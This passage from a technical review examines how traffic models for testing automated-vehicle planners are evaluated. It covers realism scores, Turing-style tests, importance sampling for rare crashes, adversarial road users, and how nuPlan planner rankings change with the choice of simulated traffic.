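That model is AutoWorld, which scored 0.7865 on the 2025 version in a comparison from March 2026. DecompGAIL, which its developers fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, scored 0.7864, SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 and the original SMART scored 0.7814. Waymo is holding no formal challenge in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but the leaderboards remain open, so newer entries may rank higher.

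The gap between AutoWorld and the original SMART is 0.005. A model could gain as much just by eliminating false collisions for 2% of road users. Such small differences are weak evidence of which model would make better test traffic, especially if the models fail in different scenes.

### SUMO against learned models

The gap between hand-written rules and the learned models is much larger. Liang ran the rule-based simulator SUMO on the Waymo scenes in a benchmark from December 2025. Liang first used the 2024 version of the score and then let three simulators run for 60 seconds, counting collisions and road departures:

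| | Realism, 8 s | Motion | Interactions | Map | Collision rate, 60 s | Off-road rate, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (8 million parameters) | 0.751 | 0.445 | 0.805 | 0.857 | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.329 | 0.715 | 0.759 | 0.47% | 0.73% |

Liang stresses that SUMO achieves 87% of SMART's score with a tiny fraction of the parameters. This percentage overstates how close SUMO comes to SMART, because even a crude model scores well above zero. Cars that kept their speed and heading scored 0.287 on the 2023 version of the scale.

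SUMO is weakest on motion, where its rules produce speeds and accelerations unlike those of people. Its closest rollouts were on average 5.8 m from the recorded paths, compared with 1.5 m for SMART. Part of this distance probably arises because Liang's program had to estimate the routes. SUMO did slightly better than TrafficBots on interactions.

Some of SUMO's score comes from commands that Liang added for parked cars, cars past the stop line and vehicles off SUMO's road network. These vehicles stand still or keep their last speed and turning rate, without reacting to anything. The commands help SUMO reproduce scenes full of parked cars, but if a planner blocks a driveway, the simulation can't show how a driver coming out of it would respond.

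A model that scores well over eight seconds may not stay realistic for a minute. TrafficBots is more realistic than SUMO over eight seconds, but over 60 seconds its collision rate is about 50 times SUMO's because small errors compound. In one of Liang's examples, a car leaves the road and keeps driving. SMART stays much more stable, though in one scene its left-turning cars fail to yield to oncoming traffic after about 50 seconds and several collide.

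The benchmark's recordings last only nine seconds, so the long test has no minute-long recording of human driving to compare with the simulation. It therefore measures stability rather than realism, and simulated cars that never moved would do very well in it.

### Why a flawless driver scores 0.72

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examined what the realism score measures by changing recorded driving in controlled ways. The first experiment used only scenes in which no recorded road user collides or leaves the road. Thirty-two copies of the recording scored 0.82, and a random policy scored 0.45.

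Cornelisse then added artificial collisions to the copies. Adding one collision to every rollout lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, removing the entire 0.25 that depends on collisions. When the collisions were added to a single rollout, at more and more time steps, the score barely changed after the first one. Given the weights, collisions in one of the 32 rollouts lower the score by only about 0.008, whether the car scrapes another once or hits something at every step.

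Errors in the recordings can also lower the scores of models that drive safely. In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The dataset shows ordinary driving, so Cornelisse thinks these collisions are almost certainly labelling errors. A simulated car that drives properly gets a likelihood near zero because it doesn't reproduce the error. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which sensor noise makes a human-driven car appear to hit the road boundary. In that scene, models that hit boundaries more often can score higher than safer ones.

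To measure the combined effect, Cornelisse compared two imaginary drivers on 5,000 scenes. One copied the recordings exactly, including their errors, and scored 0.82. The other did the same but never collided or left the road, and scored 0.72. If each trajectory counts equally, the error rates above explain only about half of this 0.10 drop, since 0.25 × (0.042 + 0.163) is about 0.05. The experiment may have included more of the noisy trajectories, or the program may give them extra weight when it combines the road users in a scene.

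Cornelisse notes that a score of 0.72 would rank 35th of 36 on the current leaderboard. That comparison is rough because the experiment used training scenes and a version of the score that excludes red lights. On the 2024 leaderboard, which also excludes red lights, 0.72 would be in the middle or lower part, close to VBD.

The score also doesn't reflect timing. Because the program pools all 80 moments of a rollout, a driver who brakes a second before another car cuts in can have the same histogram of speeds and accelerations as one who brakes a second after. Distances and times to collision would differ, but the program pools those too. Montali and colleagues chose pooling so that a simulated driver need not do everything at the same instant as the recorded one. As a result, the score is poor at detecting unrealistic reaction times, and the verdict in the cut-in at 3 m depends on reaction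 time.

### Matching a distribution or driving well

In a footnote, Cornelisse mentions a good reply to part of this critique. WOSAC measures whether simulated traffic has the same distribution as recorded traffic, and its designers do not present it as a test of driving quality. If 1% of real drivers crash in some situation, simulated traffic in which nobody crashes is unrealistic and should lose points. Montali and colleagues make the same argument about entrants who removed collisions from their rollouts, writing that distracted drivers exist and that a bad planner should sometimes collide with simulated road users.

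This argument justifies giving a flawless driver less than the maximum score, but only if the recorded crashes really happened. If they are labelling errors, a model that matches the distribution is reproducing the tracking software's errors. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset has few examples of the rare, dangerous driving their argument is about.

Cornelisse would treat collisions and road departures as hard constraints in ordinary driving and measure human-likeness separately. This suits a policy meant to drive a real car better than it suits test traffic, which would be too safe if simulated drivers could never make mistakes. Reporting safety and human-likeness separately would help for both uses. For example, Cornelisse and colleagues found that self-play without human data scored only 0.22 on the motion features, with speed and acceleration among the worst. These details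 are more useful to an engineer than the overall score of 0.68.

Some researchers have started to add their own measures. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) uses the share of physically valid scenes as its main measure and WOSAC as a supplement. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports the rate of abnormal events among all moving road users. It excludes stationary vehicles because their bounding boxes may already overlap in the recording.

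### Testing for particular human habits

Another approach is to check whether a model reproduces a known pattern in human driving. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Beyond RMSE* with recordings from two American motorways, US101 and the more congested I80. They tested three models that predict a vehicle's next five seconds from its last three. The first was a neural network, the second combined learning with a map and a check for collisions, and the third inferred each driver's goal and ignored all other traffic.

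Their first test concerned who goes first at a merge. They calculated how much earlier the merging car would arrive if both cars kept their speeds:

lead = d_h / v_h − d_m / v_m

Here d is the distance to the merging point and v is the speed, while h marks the motorway car and m the merging car. If the motorway car is 100 m away at 25 m/s and the merging car is 60 m away at 20 m/s, the merging car's lead is 4 − 3 = 1 second. People with a clear lead nearly always went first, and all three models reproduced this with R² above 0.99. Since even the model that ignores other traffic passed, the test mostly shows that the models can extrapolate speeds.

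The second test was for courtesy, meaning that a driver on the motorway changes lane to make room for a merging car. On US101, drivers changed lane significantly more often when the two cars would arrive within a second of each other, at least when the researchers looked back five seconds from the merge. None of the models showed this difference. The neural network had the smallest average error of the three, 4.5 m after five seconds compared with 5.6 and 6.2 m, yet it predicted the fewest lane changes around merges. A model can evidently keep its average error low by predicting that drivers stay in lane.

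The third test was whether drivers move to a faster lane as they close in on the car ahead. The models reproduced this to varying degrees, and some reproduced a pattern from one motorway on the other, where real drivers did not show it. The predicted cars also generally came within 0.3 m of another vehicle more often than the real ones did.

The evidence for courtesy is weaker than the rest. The researchers looked back over five different periods on two motorways, and only one of the ten comparisons was significant (p = 0.037). If there were no real effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The researchers also used only each model's most likely prediction. A model that correctly gives a lane change a 20% chance would never predict one in this test, but would sometimes produce one in a simulation that samples from all the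 possibilities. The predictions were open-loop, with every other car following its recording, so the results do not show how the models would behave as simulated traffic.

Engineers could still use the method for that purpose by running it on rollouts and comparing, for each size of lead, how often simulated and real drivers make room. This would measure a reaction that a planner encounters whenever it merges. If the rates differed, the engineers would know what to fix.

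### Driving Turing tests

People can also judge simulated drivers directly. In a driving Turing test, a person meets another vehicle and has to tell whether a human or a program is driving it.

In *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* (2026), Tang, Zillmann and colleagues connected two driving simulators in separate rooms. Thirty participants met a pink car whose driver was either a person in the other room or the i4Driving model, a hand-specified model with perception errors, delays and a response to social pressure. The pink car merged from a slip road, overtook a lorry ahead of the participant or had to swap lanes with the participant before a fork. Participants drove each situation three times with each driver and commented aloud. They believed software always controlled the car, and they rated its realism from 1 to 7.

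The researchers counted ratings of 1 to 3 as "model" and 5 to 7 as "human", and left out the 4s. By this measure participants were right 67.3% of the time, whereas guessing would give about 50%. Participants also rated the model as significantly less realistic than the human in all three situations, so they clearly noticed a difference. Tang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people could not reliably tell the two apart.

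The comments were more informative than the percentage. Half the participants remarked that the pink car failed to merge and then drove along the hard shoulder or vanished. Tang and colleagues traced this to a rule by which the model selects a car to follow in the next lane without accounting for the cars behind. Eight participants complained that the car ignored their indicator signal, which the simulator had never passed to the model. Other complaints concerned the experiment itself. For example, the pink car approached too fast on the slip road because the researchers had raised its speed so that the two cars would meet.

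In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024), participants watched videos of a car cutting in, or drove the car behind it, and said whether a human was driving the car that cut in. The researchers compared how often people took each model for a human with how often they took a real human for one. This is a better standard for passing the test because people often mistake human drivers for machines. Participants could not distinguish the human from two of the models, one of them based on game theory.

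In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driver went straight on at a junction while either a person or a language-model-based system turned left across the driver's path. The driver then guessed whether the other vehicle was controlled by a person or the system, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers judged their system to be close to human drivers. The system was a planner, not a traffic model, but the same double-blind design would work for simulated road users.

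Such tests can reveal faults that a histogram does not show, such as a car that disappears or ignores an indicator. They are much less suited to checking how often drivers do something. Tang and colleagues' participants had 90 encounters with the model in each situation. If real drivers overlook a merging car once in 10,000 encounters, a study of this size would almost certainly include no such case. A participant who did see one might well mistake it for a software fault.

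## Rare and dangerous encounters

Simulated traffic can match the speeds and gaps of everyday driving and still be wrong about crashes, because recordings contain so few of them. Average drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). The Waymo dataset behind the realism score comes from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds, or 574 hours (Montali and colleagues). A car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) would cover about 17,000 miles in that time, and an average driver would have roughly a 3% chance of crashing. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the recordings also show many other road users and Waymo did not pick the segments at random.

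Learned models, by contrast, crash far too often. In the motorway model that Bitzer and colleagues trained inside the rollout, 0.51% of cars collided within ten seconds. At 130 km/h, an average American driver's chance of crashing in ten seconds is about 0.00004%, some 10,000 times lower. Nearly all the simulated crashes are therefore errors of the model. Developers who penalise collisions or discard rollouts that contain them also remove the crashes that a distracted driver would cause. There is no reason to expect any collisions that remain despite the penalty to resemble real crashes.

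*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) warns that simulators can score well on overall statistics and still miss the kinds of collision that kill people, because validation usually counts total simulated distance and does not check which dangerous combinations occurred.

### How many runs a crash rate needs

Suppose the vehicle under test crashes in one encounter out of a million. If p is the crash probability and n the number of independent runs, an engineer can expect np crashes, with a typical random error of √(np). Relative to the crash count, the error is

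relative error ≈ 1 / √(np)

If one encounter in a million ends in a crash, estimating the crash rate with an error of 10% requires 100 crashes, and so 100 million encounters. Feng and colleagues accept a looser standard, a 90% confidence interval of ±30%, which requires about 30 crashes. One of their planners crashed an average of 1.58 times per ten million runs, so meeting that standard required 190 million runs.

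Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a crash rate by making dangerous manoeuvres more frequent in the simulation and then counting each resulting crash as less than one. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 100,000, and the vehicle under test crashes in 10% of those cases, so the crash rate is one in a million encounters. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen in every tenth encounter, 1% of runs end in a crash, and 10,000 runs produce 100 crashes. The cut-in was 10,000 times as frequent as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 0.0001, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million.

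Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, give the general form, which comes to

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · W(xᵢ), where W(x) = Π P(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)

Here xᵢ is everything that happens in run i, and I is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P is the probability the traffic model gives to manoeuvre uₖ in situation sₖ, and q is the altered probability the simulator uses instead. The weight W is the product of the ratios P/q over all the steps of the run.

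The figure of 10,000 runs assumes that every crash has the same weight. When weights vary, a few crashes with large weights dominate the average and the engineer needs more runs, twice as many if the standard deviation of the weights equals their mean. The altered probability q must also be above zero for every manoeuvre that could lead to a crash. Otherwise the estimate leaves out crashes of that type, and the engineer cannot tell from the result that they are missing.

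### When the traffic model has the wrong frequency

The probability P in the weights comes from the traffic model. Suppose real drivers make the dangerous cut-in in 3 of every 100,000 encounters, while the model assumes 1. The true crash probability is then three in a million, but the simulation gives one in a million. After 10,000 runs the estimate is 1.0 ± 0.1 per million, and after a million runs it is 1.00 ± 0.01. Running the unaltered traffic a hundred million times would give the same wrong value.

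If engineers later learn the correct frequency of an event, they can reweight the stored runs without repeating them. But someone has to record several hundred thousand encounters of that kind to tell whether a cut-in occurs in one or three of every 100,000.

Small errors in the probabilities of drivers' actions can compound over a simulated run. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a model that overstates each of six successive steps by 20% overstates the whole sequence by a factor of 1.2⁶, or about three. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) warn in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that this can make a crash rate badly wrong. They took action probabilities from about 8,200 hours of recorded driving, then adjusted them until the simulated traffic settled into realistic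 speeds and gaps. This limits the compounding in ordinary driving, but it adds no information about manoeuvres missing from the recordings.

Researchers in this field often call their estimates "unbiased". Feng and colleagues use the term to mean that the altered traffic gives the same expected result as the unaltered simulation. The guarantee covers the sampling, so it holds even if the simulated drivers behave nothing like people.

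### Altering a few manoeuvres

Feng and colleagues built the traffic for their 2021 method from motorway recordings by instrumented cars in Michigan. The recordings contain about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes. Once a second, each simulated car draws one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and +2 m/s². The probability of each action is the frequency with which recorded drivers chose it in a similar situation.

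To decide which car should become dangerous, the program computes a value for every action open to every nearby car:

criticality = P(action | situation) × P(crash | situation, action)

The tester does not know how the planner works, so the program calculates the second factor of criticality with a stand-in that follows the IDM and changes lanes by the MOBIL rule. The program alters only the car with the highest total criticality. Half the time it draws this car's action from the distribution for ordinary driving, and otherwise it draws the action in proportion to criticality. This mixture keeps the weight of any single altered action at or below 2, which limits the error a poor stand-in can cause.

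The program altered fewer than 2% of the actions of road users around the vehicle under test. Testing one planner took 87,400 runs instead of 43.9 million, and testing another took 23,200 instead of 141 million.

The speed-up applies only to crashes that the traffic model allows. An action that no recorded driver took in a given situation has zero probability and zero criticality there, so it never occurs in the simulation. A lead car in this traffic also never makes an emergency stop, because the hardest braking on the model's list of actions is 4 m/s².

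### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues (2023) replaced the criticality formula with a neural network that learns which actions to make more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because almost no training steps are relevant to a crash. The study therefore used dense reinforcement learning, which removes the steps with no threat of a crash and connects the rest. In a first experiment, where the network only had to make the vehicle under test crash, this removed 99.3% of all steps and 80.5% of the runs entirely. The network trained on the remaining steps raised the crash rate, while one trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

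Estimating a crash rate requires a different reward:

r(x) = −I(x) · W_π(x) · W_b(x)

W_π is the run's weight under the network in training, and W_b is its weight under the fixed policy that collects the training runs. The network is penalized heavily for a crash with a large weight, because the sampling produces that crash too rarely relative to its natural probability. The network therefore learns to produce the more probable crashes often, so that each one has a small weight and the estimate varies less.

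| Test | Runs with unaltered traffic | Runs with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

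On the 400 m motorway, the trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of runs. If all crashes had equal weights, about 9,400 runs would have been enough, so the uneven weights increased the number of runs needed roughly tenfold. The researchers also ran the unaltered traffic 234 million times on this road, and the crash rates from the two methods agreed, both overall and for each type of crash.

No such check was possible on the test tracks, because driving 25 million laps is not feasible. The car there was a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, but the traffic around it was virtual, as the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) explains. The track tests therefore add the real car's braking and steering, but do not help show how human drivers would have reacted.

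### NeuralNDE

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presents NeuralNDE, a traffic model that aims to reproduce real rates of crashes and near misses. The researchers recorded a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with roadside sensors and collected crash videos and police reports from the same place. The roundabout has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan, and crashes there are about 100 times as frequent per mile driven as the American average. Collecting as many crashes to fit the model would have taken far longer at most junctions.

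A neural network uses the last two seconds of movement of up to 32 vehicles to predict their next movements in steps of 0.4 seconds. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish simulated trajectories from real ones, which pushes the first towards realistic driving. The simulated drivers would still crash far too often, so the program checks at each step whether the predicted movements would make two vehicles overlap. If they would, the program sometimes allows the crash, but it usually passes the movements to a "safety mapping network", which moves the vehicles apart as if they repelled each other.

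The researchers found the probability of letting a crash happen by repeated simulation:

new probability = old probability × real crash rate / simulated crash rate

If a probability of 2% produces twice as many crashes as the real roundabout, the next attempt uses 1%. A second step sets a separate probability for each type of crash, such as rear-end or sideswipe, so that their proportions match too.

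In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE's drivers crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality. Yan and colleagues fitted the model to the crash rate and the mix of crash types, so the agreement on both shows that the fitting worked. The better evidence is that the model also came close to the real distributions of quantities they did not fit. These were crash severity and two measures of near misses, namely distances below 10 m and the time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it. The comparison of crashes is somewhat uneven, because the simulation counts any overlap as a crash, while police records omit minor contacts that nobody reported.

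Yan and colleagues tested NeuralNDE only with simulated human drivers, and they note that people may behave differently around automated vehicles. If an automated vehicle's planner makes it pull out recklessly, the program can separate the vehicles one step before contact, even if a person could not have braked in time. The program lets such crashes happen only at a rate fitted to human crashes. The reckless cut-in at 3 m could therefore pass in most runs even though the overall crash rate is right.

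### Adding human error

Several of the same researchers have since changed how crashes begin in their simulations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, concede that traffic with realistic behaviour may still have the wrong crash frequency, because the recordings contain so few dangerous events. They draw on studies that attribute about 41% of crashes to recognition errors and 33% to decision errors. At each step of their simulation, every driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a certain time.

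They then scale these probabilities until the crash types match real statistics. The predicted frequency of crash type k is

R̂ₖ = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ · Iᵢ

where Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to that type and Iᵢ is the factor by which the program scales the error. If one error causes all rear-end crashes and the simulation produces two for every three on the road, the factor is 1.5. Crash rates do not really grow in strict proportion to errors, so the program limits each factor to between 0.5 and 2, runs the simulation again and repeats the fit.

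Simulating a driver who overlooks a neighbouring vehicle is more useful than merely permitting crashes, because the planner has time to detect and avoid the driver. But crash statistics alone cannot determine both how often drivers overlook something and for how long. Many short lapses could produce the same number of crashes as a few long ones. The choice between them affects the planner's result, since in the cut-in at 12 m a one-second lapse is harmless but a four-second lapse causes a collision.

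*TeraSim* (2025), for example, tested Autoware's planner in about 6,000 simulated episodes, giving it perfect information about its surroundings. The planner crashed 0.00416 times per mile, or once every 240 miles, which is about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. This rate also depends on the simulated drivers and on how the planner was connected to the simulator, so without a comparison with road data it is weak evidence of how often Autoware would crash on a street.

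Coverage is also still disputed. *Simulating the Unseen* lists importance sampling among the methods that have improved the simulation of typical manoeuvres but left critical edge cases under-represented.

### Adversarial road users

An adversarial road user is a simulated driver, cyclist or pedestrian designed to make the vehicle under test fail. Engineers who only want to find a defect can use one without knowing how often the situation it creates occurs in real traffic.

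Some dangerous encounters are specified by hand. In a cut-in test by Liu and colleagues, a car moves in front of the vehicle under test at a chosen gap and speed, then holds that speed and reacts to nothing. The program sorts the cases by how hard the vehicle under test must brake. If that vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a car cuts in 12 m ahead at 5 m/s, it must brake at 10² / (2 × 12) = 4.2 m/s², which is demanding but possible. At a gap of 3 m it would have to brake at 16.7 m/s², which is more than tyres can deliver, so the test leaves such cases out. Queiroz and colleagues describe evolutionary searches that choose the gaps and speeds automatically by keeping the most dangerous values from each round and varying them further.

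Learned adversaries have more freedom. Strive searches the internal variables of a learned traffic model for values that produce movements ending in a collision, and LD-scene steers a diffusion model with guidance written by a language model.

Many of the failures found this way involve behaviour that no person would show. In the first experiment with dense reinforcement learning, one car cut in ahead of the vehicle under test, a second moved over from behind on the left, and a third accelerated on the right. Feng and colleagues write that the three "cooperatively encircled" it and caused a crash. Each move is ordinary on its own, but drivers who are strangers do not coordinate to cause a crash. A team that redesigns its planner to escape encirclement may make it worse in other situations.

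Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, compared Strive and LD-scene with reconstructed real crashes. Real drivers braked increasingly hard as the collision approached, while the two systems' adversarial cars mostly kept accelerating. The researchers developed a rival system, CrashSim, and one of them also led the work on NeuralNDE. A failure to react can be realistic, since a driver looking at a phone does not brake either, but such a driver has no reason to speed up towards another car.

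### Keeping adversaries human

CrashSim looks up a real crash that resembles the current scene and uses it to guide a diffusion model. Emergency reactions took up 32% of the course of events in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's simulated crashes, and 12% when the researchers removed the retrieved crashes. The retrieved crashes help, but CrashSim's drivers still react less than people do. The retrieved crashes and the real crashes used for comparison appear to come from the same collection of reconstructions, so some agreement was likely from the start.

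Peng and colleagues tested five planners in more than 4,000 generated crashes and near-crashes. The planners' normalised scores spanned a range of 0.58, compared with 0.08 in ordinary scenes. The harder test separated the planners more clearly, but the researchers did not check whether the planners would rank in the same order in real conflicts.

Engineers can also constrain the behaviour by its probability. If each of the three moves in the encirclement has a chance of one in 1,000 at that moment, all three together have a chance of one in a billion. Importance weights then reduce the crash's contribution to almost nothing, and engineers can still study the recording. This multiplication assumes that drivers choose independently, as they do in the 2021 traffic model, but real drivers respond to one another. A strict limit on probability also relies on the traffic model's estimates for rare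 behaviour, where the model is weakest, and can exclude real behaviour that is missing from every dataset.

Liu and colleagues leave unavoidable collisions out of the cut-in test, which keeps engineers from blaming a planner for crashes it could not physically have prevented. But this also hides mistakes the planner made before the cut-in. For example, a planner that stays in another driver's blind spot may be unable to avoid a collision when that driver changes lane, although it could have avoided that position ten seconds earlier. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second test, in which the vehicle drives through continuous traffic and its own earlier decisions affect whether it ends up in such a position.

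Extreme behaviour by other road users is only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### What each kind of model offers in a conflict

A replayed or reconstructed crash can show whether a planner would have avoided that particular crash, within the usual limits of replay. Yan and colleagues point out that researchers can reconstruct crashes from police reports but can rarely reconstruct near misses, because nobody records the necessary details.

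Hand-specified models let an engineer vary a conflict one parameter at a time, but an IDM car has no lapses of attention unless someone adds them, and the equation doesn't specify how often they should occur. Models built from theories of perception supply the reaction times that determine the outcome of the cut-in at 3 m, but they also need other data on how often drivers are distracted when a danger arises.

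Learned models are best at simulating the minutes before a conflict, when speeds, gaps and the positions of other vehicles determine how much room each road user has. The collisions they produce in the last seconds may result only from accumulated error.

It makes sense to combine data-driven and hand-specified models. Simulations with learned traffic can show how often a planner ends up 3 m in front of a faster car, and a perception model can predict whether an attentive driver behind it brakes in time. The share of drivers who are not looking has to come from crash statistics and studies of attention. That share is the hardest of these numbers to measure, and if inattentive drivers cause most of the crashes, getting it wrong by a factor of three makes the estimated crash rate wrong by nearly as much.

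## How the choice of traffic model changes the verdict on the software

Researchers test how much a result depends on the traffic by running the same planner through the same scenes and changing only how the other road users move. Most of these experiments use the nuPlan benchmark, which offers log replay and cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Two groups added learned traffic models to nuPlan in late 2025 and reached partly opposite conclusions.

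### nuPlan's closed-loop score

A nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds. *PC-Diffuser* (2026), which adds a safety filter to planners, gives the score for one scene as

score = Π mᵢ × Σ wⱼaⱼ

The terms aⱼ measure progress along the route, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, and their weights wⱼ add up to one. The multipliers mᵢ cover serious failures: an at-fault collision, leaving the drivable area, driving the wrong way and making hardly any progress. Each multiplier is 0, 0.5 or 1, so a single zero reduces the score for that scene to zero. nuPlan averages the scene scores and scales the result to between 0 and 100.

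The same drop in the average score can therefore have different causes. A planner that averages 90 loses about 7 points if it fails outright in 8 more scenes out of 100, but it can also lose the same 7 points by driving slightly worse in every scene.

### Replayed traffic and IDM traffic

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, ran several planners and the recorded human path through 1,118 scenes with each kind of traffic:

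| | Method | Score, replay | Score, IDM | Progress, replay | Progress, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | recording | 93.5 | 80.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 90.3 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 91.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 | 94.2 | 85.9 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 77.2 |

PDM-Closed and CaRL score almost the same in both kinds of traffic, while the two planners trained by imitation lose 7 to 8.5 points among IDM cars. Jaeger and colleagues explain that these planners learned from recorded traffic and have difficulty adapting to anything else. Most of the loss is in progress, and PlanTF's collision score improves slightly, from 94.2 to 95.2. PDM-Closed and CaRL get nearly as far among IDM cars as in recorded traffic, so the IDM cars are not simply blocking the road. The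 imitation planners probably hesitate in situations missing from their training data.

The traffic model also affects how large an improvement appears. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a newer planner, beats Diffusion Planner by 4.0 points on average over six nuPlan settings, but by 4.7 and 5.4 points in two of the settings with IDM traffic.

The recorded human path's score drops furthest, although the human drives identically in both tests. Its collision score and total score both fall by 13.2 points. The vehicle under test is a replay here, so it follows its recorded path whatever happens, while the IDM cars around it have left theirs. For example, the human may have turned left because an oncoming driver slowed to let them through. The IDM car does not slow for a vehicle outside its lane, so the two collide when the replayed car turns. A person at the wheel would have waited. The score of 80.3 is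 therefore a poor measure of human driving, because it mainly reflects how far the traffic has departed from the traffic the human was responding to.

### nuPlan-R

In nuPlan-R (November 2025), Peng, Yao and colleagues used a diffusion model instead of IDM to control the simulated cars. On randomly selected scenes, the score of the recorded human path rose from 75.9 to 94.3. PDM-Closed's score hardly changed (91.6 to 90.6), and PlanTF's rose from 78.9 to 85.0.

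Switching from IDM traffic to nuPlan-R traffic reversed the ranking of two planners on a set of hard scenes. PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while PlanTF's rose from 60.3 to 73.4. An engineer choosing between them by score would therefore pick a different planner depending on the traffic model.

Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from simplistic traffic and that nuPlan-R is the fairer test. Most of the learned planners scored higher with nuPlan-R, but one, RasterModel, scored slightly lower on both sets of scenes.

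The reversal comes from PlanTF driving better in the scenes where it avoided a score of zero, not from it crashing less. In nuPlan-R's hard scenes, PDM-Closed avoided a zero 80.9% of the time and PlanTF 79.4%. Dividing each planner's average score by these shares gives about 83 points per scene with a nonzero score for PDM-Closed and 92 for PlanTF.

The choice of scenes also works against PDM-Closed. For each of 14 scene types, the hard set contains the 20 scenes, out of 100 tested, in which PDM-Closed did worst. No other planner in the comparison had its failures selected in this way.

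Much of nuPlan-R's traffic is still log replay. At run time, the program gives each vehicle an interaction score:

I = w_d · exp(−d/d₀) + w_v · |v_rel| / max|v_rel| + w_h · (1 − |cos Δθ|)

Here d is the distance to the vehicle under test, v_rel is the relative speed, Δθ is the difference in heading, d₀ is a distance scale and the w terms are weights. The last term is 1 for a car crossing at a right angle and 0 for one travelling in the same direction. Only the highest-scoring vehicles follow the diffusion model, and the rest follow the recording. In the cut-in scene, the car behind has the same heading and a closing speed of only 3 m/s, so its score comes mainly from its distance. At a busy junction, crossing cars could outscore it, and it would then follow the recording and drive into the vehicle under test, as it does in plain replay.

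### SMART traffic in nuPlan

A month earlier, in *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) put the token model SMART into nuPlan. They trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenes and always used its most likely token so that every test was repeatable. They tested 14 planners, counting the recorded human path as one.

Nearly all scores fell when SMART replaced the IDM cars. On the standard scenes, CaRL went from 93 to 90, PDM-Closed from 93 to 89, Diffusion Planner from 83 to 78 and PlanTF from 77 to 72. Only the planner that follows the IDM kept its score, at 77. The score of the recorded human path also fell, from 80 to 76, whereas in nuPlan-R it had risen by 18 points.

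Hagedorn and colleagues found that imitation planners lost more points than rule-based planners on standard scenes (5.2 against 2.0) but fewer on hard scenes (2.8 against 4.5). The rule-based figures are averages of only two planners. On the hard scenes, the simple IDM planner lost 7 points and PDM-Closed lost 2, so the finding that rule-based planners do worse in difficult traffic depends mostly on IDM.

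The changes also depended on the manoeuvre. In lane-change scenes, 10 of the 13 planners improved with SMART traffic. SMART cars react to a vehicle entering from the next lane, while IDM cars do not. When the planner under test also follows the IDM, neither it nor the IDM traffic reacts to the other until they are in the same lane. With SMART traffic, this planner gained 9 points in lane changes and 12 in pick-up and drop-off areas. In scenes where the vehicle under test follows another car, 11 of the 13 planners did worse, and PlanTF lost 35 points. The researchers attribute the general decline to the passive driving of IDM cars, which leave large gaps and yield early.

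They also write that IDM traffic distorts the ranking of planners, but their own results show little distortion. On both sets of scenes, only planners that were adjacent or tied in the ranking changed places.

### Crowded lane changes

The largest changes came in 30 edge cases from interPlan, a benchmark that adds hand-placed vehicles to real scenes. The vehicle under test has to change lanes in light, medium or dense traffic. In dense traffic, switching the other cars from IDM to SMART cut PDM-Closed's score from 62 to 46, CaRL's from 66 to 29, and the scores of two older imitation planners from 61 to 0.

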